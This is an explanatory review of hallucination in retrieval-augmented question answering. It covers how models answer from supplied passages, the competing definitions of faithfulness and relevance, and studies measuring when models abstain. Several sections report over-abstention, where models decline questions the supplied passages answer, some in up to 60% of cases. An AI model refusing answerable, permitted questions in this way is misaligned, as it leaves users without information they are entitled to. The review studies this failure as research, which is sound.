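# Hallucination in retrieval-augmented instruction-following models: how models misjudge the relevance of supplied documents, and how this is measured

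## How a model answers from supplied documents, and what counts as a failure

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a collection of documents for passages that look useful and places them in the prompt, the text a language model reads before it writes its answer. Chatbots attached to search engines work this way, as do many tools for asking questions about a company's own files. The answer is supposed to come from the documents, not from what the model learned in training. But a model may answer when the documents do not settle the question, add claims that the documents do not support, or decline to answer when the prompt contains the answer. Researchers have called many of these failures "hallucination", a word with several incompatible meanings.

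### From a question to an answer

Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, gave the technique its name. Their system had a retriever, which finds passages, and a generator, which writes. They cut the Wikipedia of December 2018 into 21 million chunks of 100 words, and a neural network turned each chunk $z$ into a list of numbers, the vector $\mathbf{d}(z)$. Another network turned the question $x$ into a vector $\mathbf{q}(x)$. Training had adjusted the networks so that a question's vector lines up with the vectors of chunks that contain its answer. The retriever scored every chunk by

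$$p(z|x) \propto \exp\left(\mathbf{d}(z)^\top \mathbf{q}(x)\right)$$

and kept the top few, five or ten during training. The generator, a language model with 400 million parameters, read the question together with one chunk at a time, and the system averaged its predictions, giving more weight to chunks with higher scores. The standard arrangement is now simpler. As *A Systematic Literature Review of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes it, the system runs one query, takes the top passages and pastes them one after another into a fixed prompt.

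The retriever ranks passages but does not check whether any of them answers the question. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) contrasts the retriever with a web cache, which reports a miss when it lacks a page. A semantic search always returns its top passages, even when the answer lies outside the collection, so the model has to detect that the answer is missing.

Adlakha and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering*, tested four models with a very plain prompt template. Filled in with a question that Chen and colleagues use as an illustration, it looks like this:

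```
Please answer the following question given the following passages
- title: Parasite
Parasite was directed by Bong Joon-ho.
- title: Bong Joon-ho
Bong Joon-ho was born in 1969.
Question: When was Parasite's director born?
Answer:
```

The model continues the prompt from its last line. Real prompts are longer. Adlakha and colleagues supplied eight passages per question on two of their datasets and four on the third, because the models could read only a limited amount of text at once. They also wrote a second version of the instruction, which tells the model to reply "I don't know" if the answer is not in the passages and can't be inferred from them.

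A template like this relies on instruction tuning. After its first round of training, a language model has learned to continue text, and it might follow that last line with an answer or with more questions. Instruction tuning trains it further on tasks written in ordinary language, each paired with a good response, so that it can carry out a new task from a description alone. The collections range from 62 tasks to more than 1,800. Some developers then have people compare responses and train the model to produce the kind they prefer.

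Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used that method to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. On tasks where the output should contain only what is in the input, such as summarizing a document, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

But instruction tuning gives models little practice at answering from a supplied text. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) examined three instruction datasets and found few examples in which the response depended on such a text. Its explanation for the loss is that models learn from this data to give too little weight to the text in the prompt. In *Dancing in Chains* (2024), further training on tasks that do depend on a supplied text made Vicuna-7B, a small open model, more faithful to that text, but its scores for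 following instructions fell by 37.9%. Part of that fall might have come from shorter responses, but the scores also dropped considerably among responses of similar length. These were small models, now old, and the size of the effect may well differ in current ones.

### Correct, faithful, both or neither

In an example from Adlakha and colleagues, the question is where the pop group One Direction are from, and the reference answer is London, England. GPT-3.5 gives that answer but also mentions Mullingar, an Irish town. One member of the band does come from there, but the supplied passage doesn't support this.

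The response is correct and yet not fully faithful. Correctness is whether a response gives a true answer to the question, and only the part that addresses the question counts. If someone asks for the capital of Canada and the model replies "Ottawa" with a population figure attached, the figure has no bearing on correctness. Faithfulness, which some papers call groundedness, is whether everything the response asserts appears in the supplied passages or follows from them, population figure included. Adlakha and colleagues test the extra material for faithfulness and not for truth because checking its truth would take a source that knows everything. (Their main automatic measure, K-Precision, is the share of the response's words that also occur in the passage.)

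The two properties vary independently, which gives four combinations:

| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct** | One Direction are from London, and the passage has London | The same answer with Mullingar added |
| **Incorrect** | The 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars, and that is what the document has | Pencil makers replaced lead with graphite in 1835, when according to the passage pencils never contained lead |

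The pencil answer is a real output from Google's Flan-T5. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) invented the Olympic document for an example in *HalluLens*, a set of hallucination tests from Meta. In the example, the user asks where the Games took place according to the document, and the model answers Paris. They count this as a hallucination even though Paris is true. Answering Mars would have been faithful to the document, but it would have misinformed anyone who wanted to know about the actual Games.

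A response can be faithful but incorrect even when the document is true. *The Distracting Effect* (Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues, 2025) pairs the question "When was Abraham Lincoln born?" with a passage giving the birth date of his eldest son, Robert. The passage fully supports a response that gives this date as Robert's, but that response doesn't answer the question.

### What "hallucination" means

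Whether Mullingar is a hallucination depends on the definition. Early definitions compared the output with the source text. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) reports that machine translation researchers first used the word for translations that had nothing to do with the original sentence. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) counts any part of a summary that the document does not support as a hallucination, even if it is true. The paper calls a hallucination intrinsic if it misrepresents material in the document and extrinsic if it adds material from elsewhere. One of its examples is a summary that correctly dates a London mayoral election to 2016, a year the article never mentions. Mullingar would also be an extrinsic hallucination under this definition.

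In 2020 the difference between unsupported and false claims hardly mattered in practice. Maynez and colleagues had annotators read one-sentence summaries that journalists and four automatic systems wrote for 500 BBC articles. More than 70% of the summaries contained hallucinations, and over 90% of the extrinsic ones, which add information not found in the article, were wrong. However, systems built on pretrained models had the largest share of extrinsic hallucinations that were true. The more factual knowledge a model has acquired in training, the more often its unsupported claims should be true.

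Other researchers use "hallucination" for falsehoods. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucinations as plausible false statements, but notes that the word is also commonly used for output not grounded in the training data or the prompt. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) is stricter and counts an incorrect response only if the model expresses no doubt. Mullingar is not a hallucination by either paper's definition. Kim, Gal and colleagues also reviewed the 91 text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title at five major conferences from 2021 to 2025, and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Bang and colleagues compare a response with the prompt and the training data, regardless of whether it is true. By their definition, a model whose training data end in September 2023 is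 out of date but not hallucinating if it names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics host.

Liu and colleagues try to reconcile these views by defining a hallucination as a claim that is false relative to a stated "reference world", with a rule for which source takes priority when sources conflict. Suppose a passage puts Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street, and a model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarization researcher would mark the reply as a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while someone testing general knowledge would accept it. The scheme forces people to state what they are checking against, but it counts only false claims as hallucinations. If a model invents a population of two million for a fictional country, and the retrieved document gives no population figure, the scheme labels the claim "unknown", whereas Maynez and colleagues would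 count it as a hallucination. Their test seems more useful for RAG, because a reader who relies on the documents has no basis for believing that number.

From here on, "hallucination" means any claim in a response that the supplied passages do not support, whether the claim is true or false. Where a study defines the term differently, its definition appears beside the figure. "Incorrect" means that an answer is false, whether or not the passages support it.

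### On topic, relevant, containing the answer, sufficient

The word "relevant" is also ambiguous, covering at least four different properties. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, point out that it can mean anything from sharing a topic with the question to directly containing the answer.

A passage is on topic if it concerns the same people, things or events as the question, as the passage about Lincoln's son does. TREC, a long-running series of evaluations of search systems, grades passages on a scale from 0 to 3, which *UMBRELA* (2024) reproduces. Grade 1 is for passages like this one, which seem related to the query but don't answer it. Grade 3 is for passages that are devoted to the query and contain the exact answer.

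A relevant passage contains information that helps answer the question. If the question is "When was the director of *Parasite* born?", the sentence naming Bong Joon-ho as the director is relevant because it identifies the person, even though it does not give the year. Studies apply this definition inconsistently. Amiraz and colleagues describe a relevant passage as one that contains the answer, or part of it, along with useful context. In their experiments, however, they count a passage as relevant only if it contains or logically implies the reference answer, which would exclude the *Parasite* sentence.

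A passage can also contain the answer string, the exact words of the reference answer, without giving evidence for that answer. *Evidentiality-guided Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Asai et al., 2021) gives the example of a question asking who enforces the Pendleton Act of 1883, an American law on hiring civil servants. The reference answer is the United States Civil Service Commission. One retrieved passage contains that name only because the man who wrote the Act later chaired the commission. The researchers read the top passages for 20 questions where the answer string was present, a very small sample, and in 30% of the cases the passages with the string gave no evidence for the answer. Joren and colleagues had 115 hand-labelled cases, chosen to be difficult. The presence of the answer string matched the human verdict on whether the context was sufficient in 81% of them.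 This string test erred in both directions, and missed about a quarter of the sufficient cases.

Context is sufficient when its passages together contain enough information for a definite answer. The two *Parasite* passages are sufficient only as a pair, because one lacks the year and the other lacks the link to the film. *SURE-RAG* (2026) treats sufficiency as a property of the whole set. Sufficient context can still be false, as with the document that puts the Olympics on Mars, which contains enough information for a definite but wrong answer.

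### When to answer and when to abstain

The model should answer from the passages if they are sufficient and abstain, or decline to answer, if they are not. The reply "1969" is a missed abstention if the prompt contains only the sentence about the director, even though the reply is true. "I don't know" is an over-abstention if the prompt contains both passages.

Researchers disagree about when a model should abstain. Joren and colleagues let the model combine the passages with its parametric knowledge, which is what it can state from training alone, and want it to abstain only when the two together fall short. By that standard, "1969" is the right reply to the lone sentence. Adlakha and colleagues treat abstaining on irrelevant passages as part of being faithful. Their stricter rule is easier to apply because an evaluator needs to know only what is in the prompt, not what the model remembers.

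Both errors are common. Chen and colleagues told 12 open models to reply "unanswerable" when the documents lacked the answer, then gave each model 300 questions with sufficient passages and 300 without. The models answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of the questions they should have declined, and declined up to 29.7% of those they should have answered. Models that did well on one measure often did badly on the other. Qwen3-14B answered 40.7% of the insufficient cases and refused 27.0% of the sufficient ones, while Zephyr-7B answered 82.7% and refused 3.0%. The largest of the 12 had 32 billion parameters, so these rates are weak evidence about the leading commercial systems. Commercial models also decline questions they should answer. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), the highest rate of this error was 25.9%, for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic has since superseded.

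### Why a provider may want faithfulness anyway

A true answer can still count as a failure if it comes from the model's memory rather than the supplied documents, because the provider of a RAG system usually cannot tell, for a given question, whether that memory is right. When the documents are private, the model's memory is unlikely to be right, because the training data did not include them, and anything the model adds about a company's internal affairs is a guess.

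When facts change, replacing the documents can also update a model's answers without retraining. Lewis and colleagues took 82 political offices, such as the presidency of Peru, whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018. With the 2016 Wikipedia to search, their system named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly, and with the 2018 Wikipedia it named 68% of the 2018 leaders. When the Wikipedia and the leaders came from different years, accuracy fell to 12% in one direction and 4% in the other. A model that answered from memory would have named the same people with either Wikipedia, so these low scores show that the system's answers followed the documents.

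Faithful answers are also easier to check, since a reader can trace each claim back to a passage. Nobody can do that with Mullingar.

Requiring faithfulness excludes some true answers. On one dataset of Google queries, the system that Lewis and colleagues built correctly answered 11.8% of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the answer. Maynez and colleagues argued that a model should be allowed to use background knowledge if it is true and improves a summary. That may be reasonable for a general-purpose assistant, but it is much harder to defend in a tool that answers from a hospital's current protocols, because a dose that was correct last year could now be wrong.

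## Irrelevant passages and the instruction to say "I don't know"

In 2023 Adlakha and colleagues tested whether four models could tell a useful passage from a useless one. They gave each model a passage that almost certainly did not answer the question and counted how often it declined to answer. They then repeated the test with the gold passage, which annotators had marked as containing the answer. GPT-3.5 and Llama-2 declined most of the time when given the useless passages, but on Natural Questions, a set of Google queries, they also declined about half the time when given the gold passage.

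### The abstention experiment

The four models differ mainly in how they were trained to follow instructions. The 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5 was trained on more than 1,800 tasks, over 200 of them question answering. The 7-billion-parameter Alpaca was trained on example responses generated by GPT-3. GPT-3.5 is a commercial OpenAI model whose exact training data are not public. The Llama-2 model used here is the 7-billion-parameter chat version, which had extra training on dialogue.

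The questions came from three datasets. Natural Questions has 3,610 questions. HotpotQA has 7,405, each of which takes at least two Wikipedia passages to answer. TopiOCQA has 2,514, each a turn in a conversation, so the model also reads the earlier turns.

To find an irrelevant passage for each question, the researchers ranked the passages in the collection and took the 1,001st. A passage ranked that low tends to share a broad subject with the question and little else. In their example, a question about a Tom Cruise film is paired with a passage about a Korean film he had no part in.

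In early trials, Flan-T5 and Alpaca never abstained when told only to answer from the passages. The researchers therefore switched to their second instruction, which included the "I don't know" clause. They counted a response as an abstention if it contained that phrase or an equivalent they had seen in the output.

| Question set | Model | Abstained on irrelevant passage | Abstained on gold passage | Average rate of right behaviour |
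|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | GPT-3.5 | 98.4% | 47.4% | 75.5% |
| | Llama-2 | 97.8% | 57.8% | 70.0% |
| | Flan-T5 | 92.0% | 24.8% | 83.6% |
| | Alpaca | 0.0% | 0.0% | 50.0% |
| HotpotQA | GPT-3.5 | 98.2% | 25.5% | 86.4% |
| | Llama-2 | 97.7% | 61.5% | 68.1% |
| | Flan-T5 | 77.1% | 1.6% | 87.8% |
| | Alpaca | 0.1% | 0.1% | 50.0% |
| TopiOCQA | GPT-3.5 | 88.2% | 31.8% | 78.2% |
| | Llama-2 | 79.1% | 52.4% | 63.4% |
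| | Flan-T5 | 40.8% | 7.7% | 66.6% |
| | Alpaca | 1.3% | 0.8% | 50.3% |

The last column is calculated from the other two and does not appear in the paper. It averages the share of irrelevant passages on which the model abstained and the share of gold passages on which it answered. For GPT-3.5 on Natural Questions, that is (98.4 + 52.6) / 2 = 75.5. "Right" here means only that the model made the correct choice between answering and declining, so the answer itself could still be wrong.

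Neither rate means much alone. A program that always printed "I don't know" would score 100% on irrelevant passages and beat GPT-3.5. Alpaca has a perfect score on the gold passages of Natural Questions, but only because it answers whatever it is shown. Averaging the two rates gives both always abstaining and always answering 50%, the same as tossing a coin. It also moves Flan-T5 from third place on the irrelevant passages of Natural Questions to first overall on that dataset. Some of that lead probably comes from its training data, which included other questions from Natural Questions and HotpotQA. On TopiOCQA, which it had not been trained on, Flan-T5 abstained on only 40.8% of the irrelevant passages and fell behind GPT-3.5.

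One weakness of the average is that it assumes half of all questions come without a passage containing the answer. If nine in ten came with the gold passage, Alpaca would behave correctly 90% of the time and GPT-3.5 only 57%. Alpaca, which ignores the passages, would then score higher unless the scoring penalised a wrong answer more heavily than an abstention.

A single rate can mislead for newer models too. For *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) took 100 questions from Natural Questions that all their leading models could answer and edited each question or its passage. Some edits made the question unanswerable, while others were slight enough that a competent model should still answer. GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of the questions it should have declined, but it also declined more than 60% of those it should have answered.

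### The same instruction with ordinary search results

In a deployed system, the retrieved passage may be gold or useless, and no label shows which. Adlakha and colleagues therefore tested both instructions again with the passages the retriever returned, and measured recall, the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the response. On Natural Questions, GPT-3.5's recall fell from 57.98 with the plain instruction to 34.10 with the instruction to say "I don't know". Llama-2 fell from 59.28 to 44.03 and Flan-T5 from 54.03 to 50.52, while Alpaca, which hardly reacted to the new wording, lost less than a point.

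Much of the drop came from models declining to answer when they didn't need to. When the gold passage was among the eight supplied, GPT-3.5 declined 2.2% of the time under the plain instruction and 39.0% under the second. Llama-2's rate rose from 0.2% to 61.5% on HotpotQA.

But these refusals cannot explain all of GPT-3.5's loss on Natural Questions. The retriever found the gold passage for only 36.8% of the questions. Even if every extra refusal on those questions had replaced a perfect answer, recall would have fallen by 0.368 × 36.8, or about 13.5 points, and it fell by nearly 24. Most of the other ten points presumably came from questions without the gold passage, where GPT-3.5 had been finding the answer in another passage or in its memory. Refusing was correct under the instruction if GPT-3.5 had been answering from memory, but a mistake if another passage held the answer. The published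 figures do not separate the two cases.

GPT-3.5 did become more faithful in exchange. Its K-Precision, the word-overlap measure, rose from 81.5% to 96.3%, but some of that gain is automatic because the researchers counted "I don't know" as fully faithful.

### How hard the test was

Passages from beyond rank 1,000 are easy to reject because they resemble the question much less than the top five or ten results that a retriever supplies. GPT-3.5's 98.4% is therefore probably far above what it would manage in use. On legal questions, *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) reports correct refusals in 95.0% of cases with randomly chosen passages and 90.0% with off-topic passages picked by a crude measure of word similarity. Passages that ordinary search methods ranked highly were much easier to mistake for evidence.

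Some gold passages are also irrelevant. For a separate check on faithfulness, Adlakha and colleagues had annotators read 600 sampled responses with their gold passages and first judge whether each passage was relevant to the question. They judged 56 of the 600 (9.3%) irrelevant, so a model would have been right to decline in those cases. GPT-3.5 abstained on 47% of Natural Questions questions when given gold passages. If the same share of those passages is irrelevant, at least 38 of the 47 percentage points are still errors. Adlakha and colleagues do not report how the 56 were spread over the three question sets, so the share on Natural Questions could be higher.

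### NoMIRACL: useless passages from the top ten

In *Knowing When You Don't Know*, Thakur, Bonifacio and colleagues (2023) built a harder test, the NoMIRACL dataset. It covers 18 languages: Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, English, Finnish, French, German, Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese, Korean, Persian, Russian, Spanish, Swahili, Telugu, Thai and Yoruba. They hired 31 native speakers to write questions inspired by short snippets of Wikipedia. For each question, a search system fetched up to ten passages from the Wikipedia in that language, and annotators marked each one as relevant or not.

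Questions went into the non-relevant subset if all their passages were irrelevant, and into the relevant subset if at least one was relevant. Together the subsets hold about 56,000 questions. The irrelevant passages are ones that a search engine ranked near the top. For example, a search for what the AC button on a calculator stands for returned a passage about AC voltage controllers and another about calculator keyboards, neither of which explains the button.

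The models in this test do not write an answer. The prompt tells them to reply "Yes, answer is present" or "I don't know", which gives two error rates:

- The hallucination rate is the share of questions in the non-relevant subset for which the model replies that an answer is present.
- The error rate is the share of questions in the relevant subset for which it replies "I don't know".

Replies that take neither form don't count towards either rate. The paper's "hallucination" is closer to a missed abstention, because the model doesn't make anything up.

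GPT-4 had an average hallucination rate of 35.5% on up to 250 questions per language and subset. The Llama-2 and Orca-2 models and Aya-101, a model built for 101 languages, were all above 80%. Mixtral had the lowest rate, 17.4%, but it failed to recognise the answer for more than 40% of the questions in the relevant subset. GPT-4 had the best balance between avoiding hallucination and recognising answers.

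Llama-2's abstention rate differed widely between two experiments. The 7-billion-parameter chat version abstained on 97.8% of the irrelevant passages in Adlakha and colleagues' experiment, but it said "I don't know", or something equivalent, for only 3.2% of NoMIRACL's English questions. NoMIRACL's passages were harder, and there were ten of them instead of one. The model also seems to have had trouble with the required reply format, since it just repeated the question or the instructions in 30.8% of cases. Nobody has varied these factors separately, so it is not clear how much of the gap comes from the passages. GPT-3.5 had less trouble with the format, but it still claimed that an answer was present for 44.4% of the English questions that had none.

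Hallucination rates were lowest in Swahili and Yoruba. Thakur and colleagues suggest that the search returns passages that are easier to dismiss in these languages because their Wikipedias are small. But a low rate in Yoruba may mean only that the model can't read the passages well enough to claim an answer. Llama-3-8B's hallucination rate in Yoruba was 1.6%, and its error rate was 91.7%, so it was saying "I don't know" to nearly everything. In Chinese, its hallucination rate was 64.4% and its error rate was 6.0%.

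The labels are also imperfect. Reviewers who re-annotated some of the passages agreed with the original judgement on a little over 80% of them. Each question has ten passages, so some questions labelled unanswerable may have an answer in one of them.

### Models told to answer only from the context

A stricter instruction can make a model comply every time, at least with easy passages. *In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) tested a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B that runs on an ordinary laptop, using questions about well-known people and places. The prompt told the model to answer only from the context and to say "Not enough information" if the context was insufficient.

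| What the model received | Correct | Abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Passages from the retriever | 77.6% | 12.2% |
| No passages, and an instruction to use its own knowledge | 83.7% | 0.0% |
| Three true but off-topic passages | 0.0% | 100.0% |

Each row covers 147 runs. With off-topic passages the model abstained every time, although it could answer most of the questions from memory. It also did slightly worse with the retriever than with no passages. When asked which team Colin Kaepernick played for, it named the San Francisco 49ers without them, but replied "Not enough information" when the retriever failed to find the fact.

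Llama makes no mistakes with the off-topic passages under the stricter rule of Adlakha and colleagues, but most of the 147 abstentions count as mistakes under the rule of Joren and colleagues, which allows answers from memory.

The result of 147 out of 147 shows less than it seems to. The runs cover only 37 distinct questions, and a model that failed on 8% of questions would still have about a one in twenty chance of failing on none of them. Fasolino also detected abstentions by searching for fixed phrases and did not check the labels against human judgement. The passages were plainly off topic, as in the 2023 experiment.

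Larger and newer models obey much less when the passages come from the top of the ranking. Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, tested search agents, which are models that write their own search queries and can search again if they need to. For each question, the researchers deleted the Wikipedia articles that answer it, so that the search tool returned the best of what was left. The basic prompt already allowed the agent to reply "unknown" if it could not answer. A second version added one sentence, telling the agent that it must answer "unknown" rather than guess if the search results contain no evidence for an answer. On 257 questions from Natural Questions, the added sentence had these effects:

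| Agent | Abstained | Wrong answer | Right answer from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 15.2% → 19.5% | 79.0% → 75.5% | 4.3% → 3.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.4% → 33.5% | 69.6% → 59.9% | 5.8% → 5.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.6% → 24.9% | 50.6% → 48.6% | 14.8% → 9.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.8% → 11.3% | 35.0% → 30.0% | 35.0% → 31.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.4% → 21.4% | 52.9% → 50.6% | 41.6% → 22.2% |

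(The rows do not add up to 100% because some runs ended without any answer.)

Opus 5.5, the strongest model in the test, abstained on about a fifth of the questions on which it should have abstained. Nearly all of its new abstentions replaced right answers from memory, which fell by 19.4 points, while wrong answers fell by only 2.3. Opus may have become more honest about having no evidence without getting better at spotting its own errors. The wrong answers may be overcounted, because answers were scored by exact match with the reference answer.

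Unlike GPT-3.5 in 2023, these agents were about as accurate with the instruction as without it on questions that the index could answer. With the full index, Opus 5.5 got 54.1% of the Natural Questions right under the basic prompt and 54.9% with the instruction added.

### What rewording changes

Models may need explicit permission to abstain even when they are given no passages. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5-turbo on 100 questions without passages and counted any answer as an error. Without an instruction to abstain, all three models answered every question. With one, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini abstained on all 100 and GPT-3.5-turbo on 62.

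A model trained with an instruction to say "I don't know" may still need that instruction at test time. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), half of the training prompts told the model to say "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When the researchers left the instruction out of the test prompts, accuracy on these questions dropped to zero.

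When a prompt allows abstention, changing its wording can make the model more or less cautious without making it more accurate. Thakur and colleagues tried three changes to their prompt on Mistral-7B. They told the model it was an evaluator, repeated the instructions at the end, or asked for a step-by-step explanation before the verdict.

| Prompt | Hallucination rate | Error rate | Average rate of right behaviour |
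|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40.0% | 25.5% | 67.3% |
| With a role | 48.7% | 19.2% | 66.1% |
| With instructions repeated | 55.9% | 10.3% | 66.9% |
| With an explanation | 30.3% | 33.8% | 68.0% |

The last column, which is not in the paper, again averages the rates of correct decisions on the two subsets. The hallucination rate varies by more than 25 points, but the average varies by no more than two. So these changes affected how readily Mistral-7B said "I don't know", but hardly improved its ability to tell when it should. This is one small model, but further training can have much the same effect. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested three models trained to abstain, and the models they came from, on questions about the video game *Minecraft*. One of the trained models, Trust-Align 3B, abstained on 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, up from 35.7% for the original,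 but attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones.

Where an instruction appears can matter as much as its wording. Chandradevan and colleagues also had the search tool return a short message instead of passages when the answer was missing. With a message that the search had found nothing reliable, Claude Haiku 4.5 abstained on 34.2% of the Natural Questions. Adding a suggestion to try another query or answer "unknown" raised this to 69.6%. The rate was 24.9% when a similar instruction was in the system prompt and the passages were still supplied. Opus 5.5 abstained more often with the instruction in the system prompt (21.4%) than with the suggestion in the tool's message (5.4%). A warning above the passages that they might be irrelevant barely changed either model's abstention rate.

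Longer rules do not clearly help either. In *EnterpriseRAG*, Miao, Sun and colleagues (2026) based their test on logs from working business systems. Some prompts contained explicit rules for handling evidence, such as how to cite it and what to do about gaps. When the documents lacked the answer, only 2 of 13 models showed a statistically significant difference in how often they declined between prompts with and without such rules. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, declined 42.7% of these questions overall. All 13 models were better at pointing out contradictions between documents when the prompt contained rules of this kind, perhaps because a contradiction appears in the text, whereas a model has to infer that something is missing. The results on declining are weak evidence against such rules, because the researchers did not assign the rules at random and, with only 69 prompts without them,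 the comparison would usually miss an improvement of ten points.

Earlier remarks in a conversation can also change how often a model abstains. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), a confident claim in an earlier assistant turn cut the abstention rate of Google's Gemma by 31.9 points when the evidence was neutral. When a user insisted on the claim, the rate for OpenAI's gpt-oss rose by 41.3 points, while Gemma's barely changed. But the user also asked the model to confirm the claim, and a reply that it couldn't confirm it counted as an abstention.

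These studies define abstention differently, which affects comparisons between them. Adlakha and colleagues looked for "I don't know" and similar phrases. The judge model in *AbstentionBench* (2025) also counts responses that express high uncertainty or point out a problem with the question. Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro are stricter and give no credit to a model that declines by asserting, without evidence, that the thing in the question does not exist. When they counted such denials as abstentions, their findings about retrieval held, but those about step-by-step reasoning and newer models changed.

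## Distracting passages

Some irrelevant passages do far more harm than others. A distracting passage is an irrelevant passage that resembles an answer closely enough that the model answers from it. A passage from beyond rank 1,000 is easy to dismiss, but the top search results often include passages that concern the right person or event and contain the right kind of answer to a slightly different question.

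Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023), in *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*, give the example of asking Llama-2-13B who plays Jason on the soap opera *General Hospital*. The model answered correctly without any passage, but incorrectly when the prompt included one about Jason Gerhardt, an actor known for playing a character called Cooper Barrett. The passage is about an actor named Jason and a television role, but it doesn't include the name of the actor who plays the character Jason.

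The researchers also read cases in which retrieval had turned a right answer into a wrong one, 40 for each combination of question set and passage type. On Natural Questions, the wrong answer appeared in the passage in 77% of the cases with a near miss (a passage from the bottom of Google's first page of results) and in 37% of those with a random passage (one from a search for a different question). Near misses therefore seem to cause errors mostly by supplying a wrong answer. Random passages must also cause errors in some other way, since most of the wrong answers they led to were not in them.

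### From irrelevant sentences to distracting passages

Robin Jia and Percy Liang showed in 2017 that distracting sentences could mislead question-answering systems. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, tested large language models for a similar weakness in arithmetic. They made many variants of 100 school problems, each with one irrelevant sentence added. In one problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years, and the question is how old Jessica is now. The added sentence compares Jessica's age twenty years ago with that of Claire's father. OpenAI's Codex, shown one worked example, solved 95% of the original problems and 72.4% of the altered ones. Its accuracy was 80.7% when the added sentence was off topic and 63.1% when it was on topic. Telling the model it could ignore irrelevant information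 raised its accuracy on the altered problems to 77.8%.

*The Power of Noise* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2024) brought the distinction to RAG. If someone asks for the colour of Napoleon's horse, a passage about the colour of his wife Joséphine's horse is distracting, while a passage on an unrelated topic is random. Llama 2 answered 56.4% of questions correctly from the gold passage alone. Placing one distracting passage before the gold one cut this to 42.8%, and one random passage cut it to 48.6%. With 14 random passages, however, accuracy rose to 58.6%, and the researchers concluded that random text can help.

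That conclusion has not held up. In *The Powerless Noise*, Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026) got the same results with the original settings, but found that those settings often spoiled the answers. The original experiment cut off every response after 15 tokens (words or pieces of words), and its prompt invited the model to reply "NO-RES" if it found no answer. Llama 3 scored only 14.6% with the gold passage alone, mostly because it filled its responses with placeholder text, and 68.7% with 12 random passages added. With a simpler prompt and room for 100 tokens, Llama 2 scored 81.3% with the gold passage alone and 78.9% with 14 random ones added. The team did not retest distracting passages with the improved settings, so the drop of nearly 14 points reported in 2024 may not show accurately how much harm they do. Later experiments with other prompts did still find harm.

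### How near misses compete with the gold passage

Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, trace part of the damage to attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs the earlier text when it chooses the next token. The model gives each earlier token a score and converts the scores into shares that add up to 1. A token's share grows exponentially with its score. If a fraction $p$ of the distractors are near misses and the rest are weaker, the gold passage's share is

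$$\alpha(p) = \frac{1}{1 + (1-p)\,a + p\,b + c}$$

Here $a$ is the combined pull of the distractors, relative to the gold passage, if all of them were weak, $b$ is their pull if all were near misses, and $c$ is the pull of the rest of the prompt.

In the paper's illustration, the gold passage scores 9, a near miss 8 and filler text 1. With 100 distractors of the same length as the gold passage, $a$ is $100e^{-8}$, or 0.03, and $b$ is $100e^{-1}$, or 36.8. Ignoring $c$, the gold passage gets 97% of the attention when all the distractors are filler. Most of the drop comes from the first ten near misses, which reduce its share to 21%. If all 100 distractors are near misses, its share is 3%.

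Accuracy followed a similar curve. The researchers tested models with 7 to 80 billion parameters on prompts of up to 128,000 tokens, which contained the gold passage and varying mixtures of near misses and weaker text. For Qwen2.5-7B on Natural Questions, with filler as the weaker text, 58% of the total loss in accuracy came with the first 10% of near misses, compared with the 10% expected if every near miss did equal harm.

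This explains how a model can overlook the gold passage, but not why it answers when its only passage is related to the question but doesn't contain the answer. In that case, there is no gold passage to overlook. The likelier explanation, based on Yoran and colleagues' error counts, is that the related passage contains a plausible wrong answer that the model can use.

A related passage that doesn't contain the answer can occasionally help. *Llama See, Llama Do* (2025) asked Llama-3.1-8B to complete a sentence about the language spoken in Argentina, and the model's top continuations were "love" and "football". When a sentence saying that Russian is the main language of Russia came first, the top continuation changed to "Spanish". The model had already learned the answer, and the sentence about Russia indicated that the prompt called for a language.

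### Measuring the distracting effect

A passage that fools one model may not fool another, and some near misses are more convincing than others. Amiraz and colleagues therefore replaced the two categories, distracting and random, with a score between 0 and 1. For a question $q$, an irrelevant passage $p$ and a given model, the distracting effect is

$$\mathrm{DE}_q(p) = 1 - P(\text{NO-RESPONSE} \mid q, p)$$

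To calculate it, they

1. check that the passage really is irrelevant. They exclude it if it contains the reference answer, or if an entailment model, which judges whether one text follows from another, finds that the passage supports that answer.
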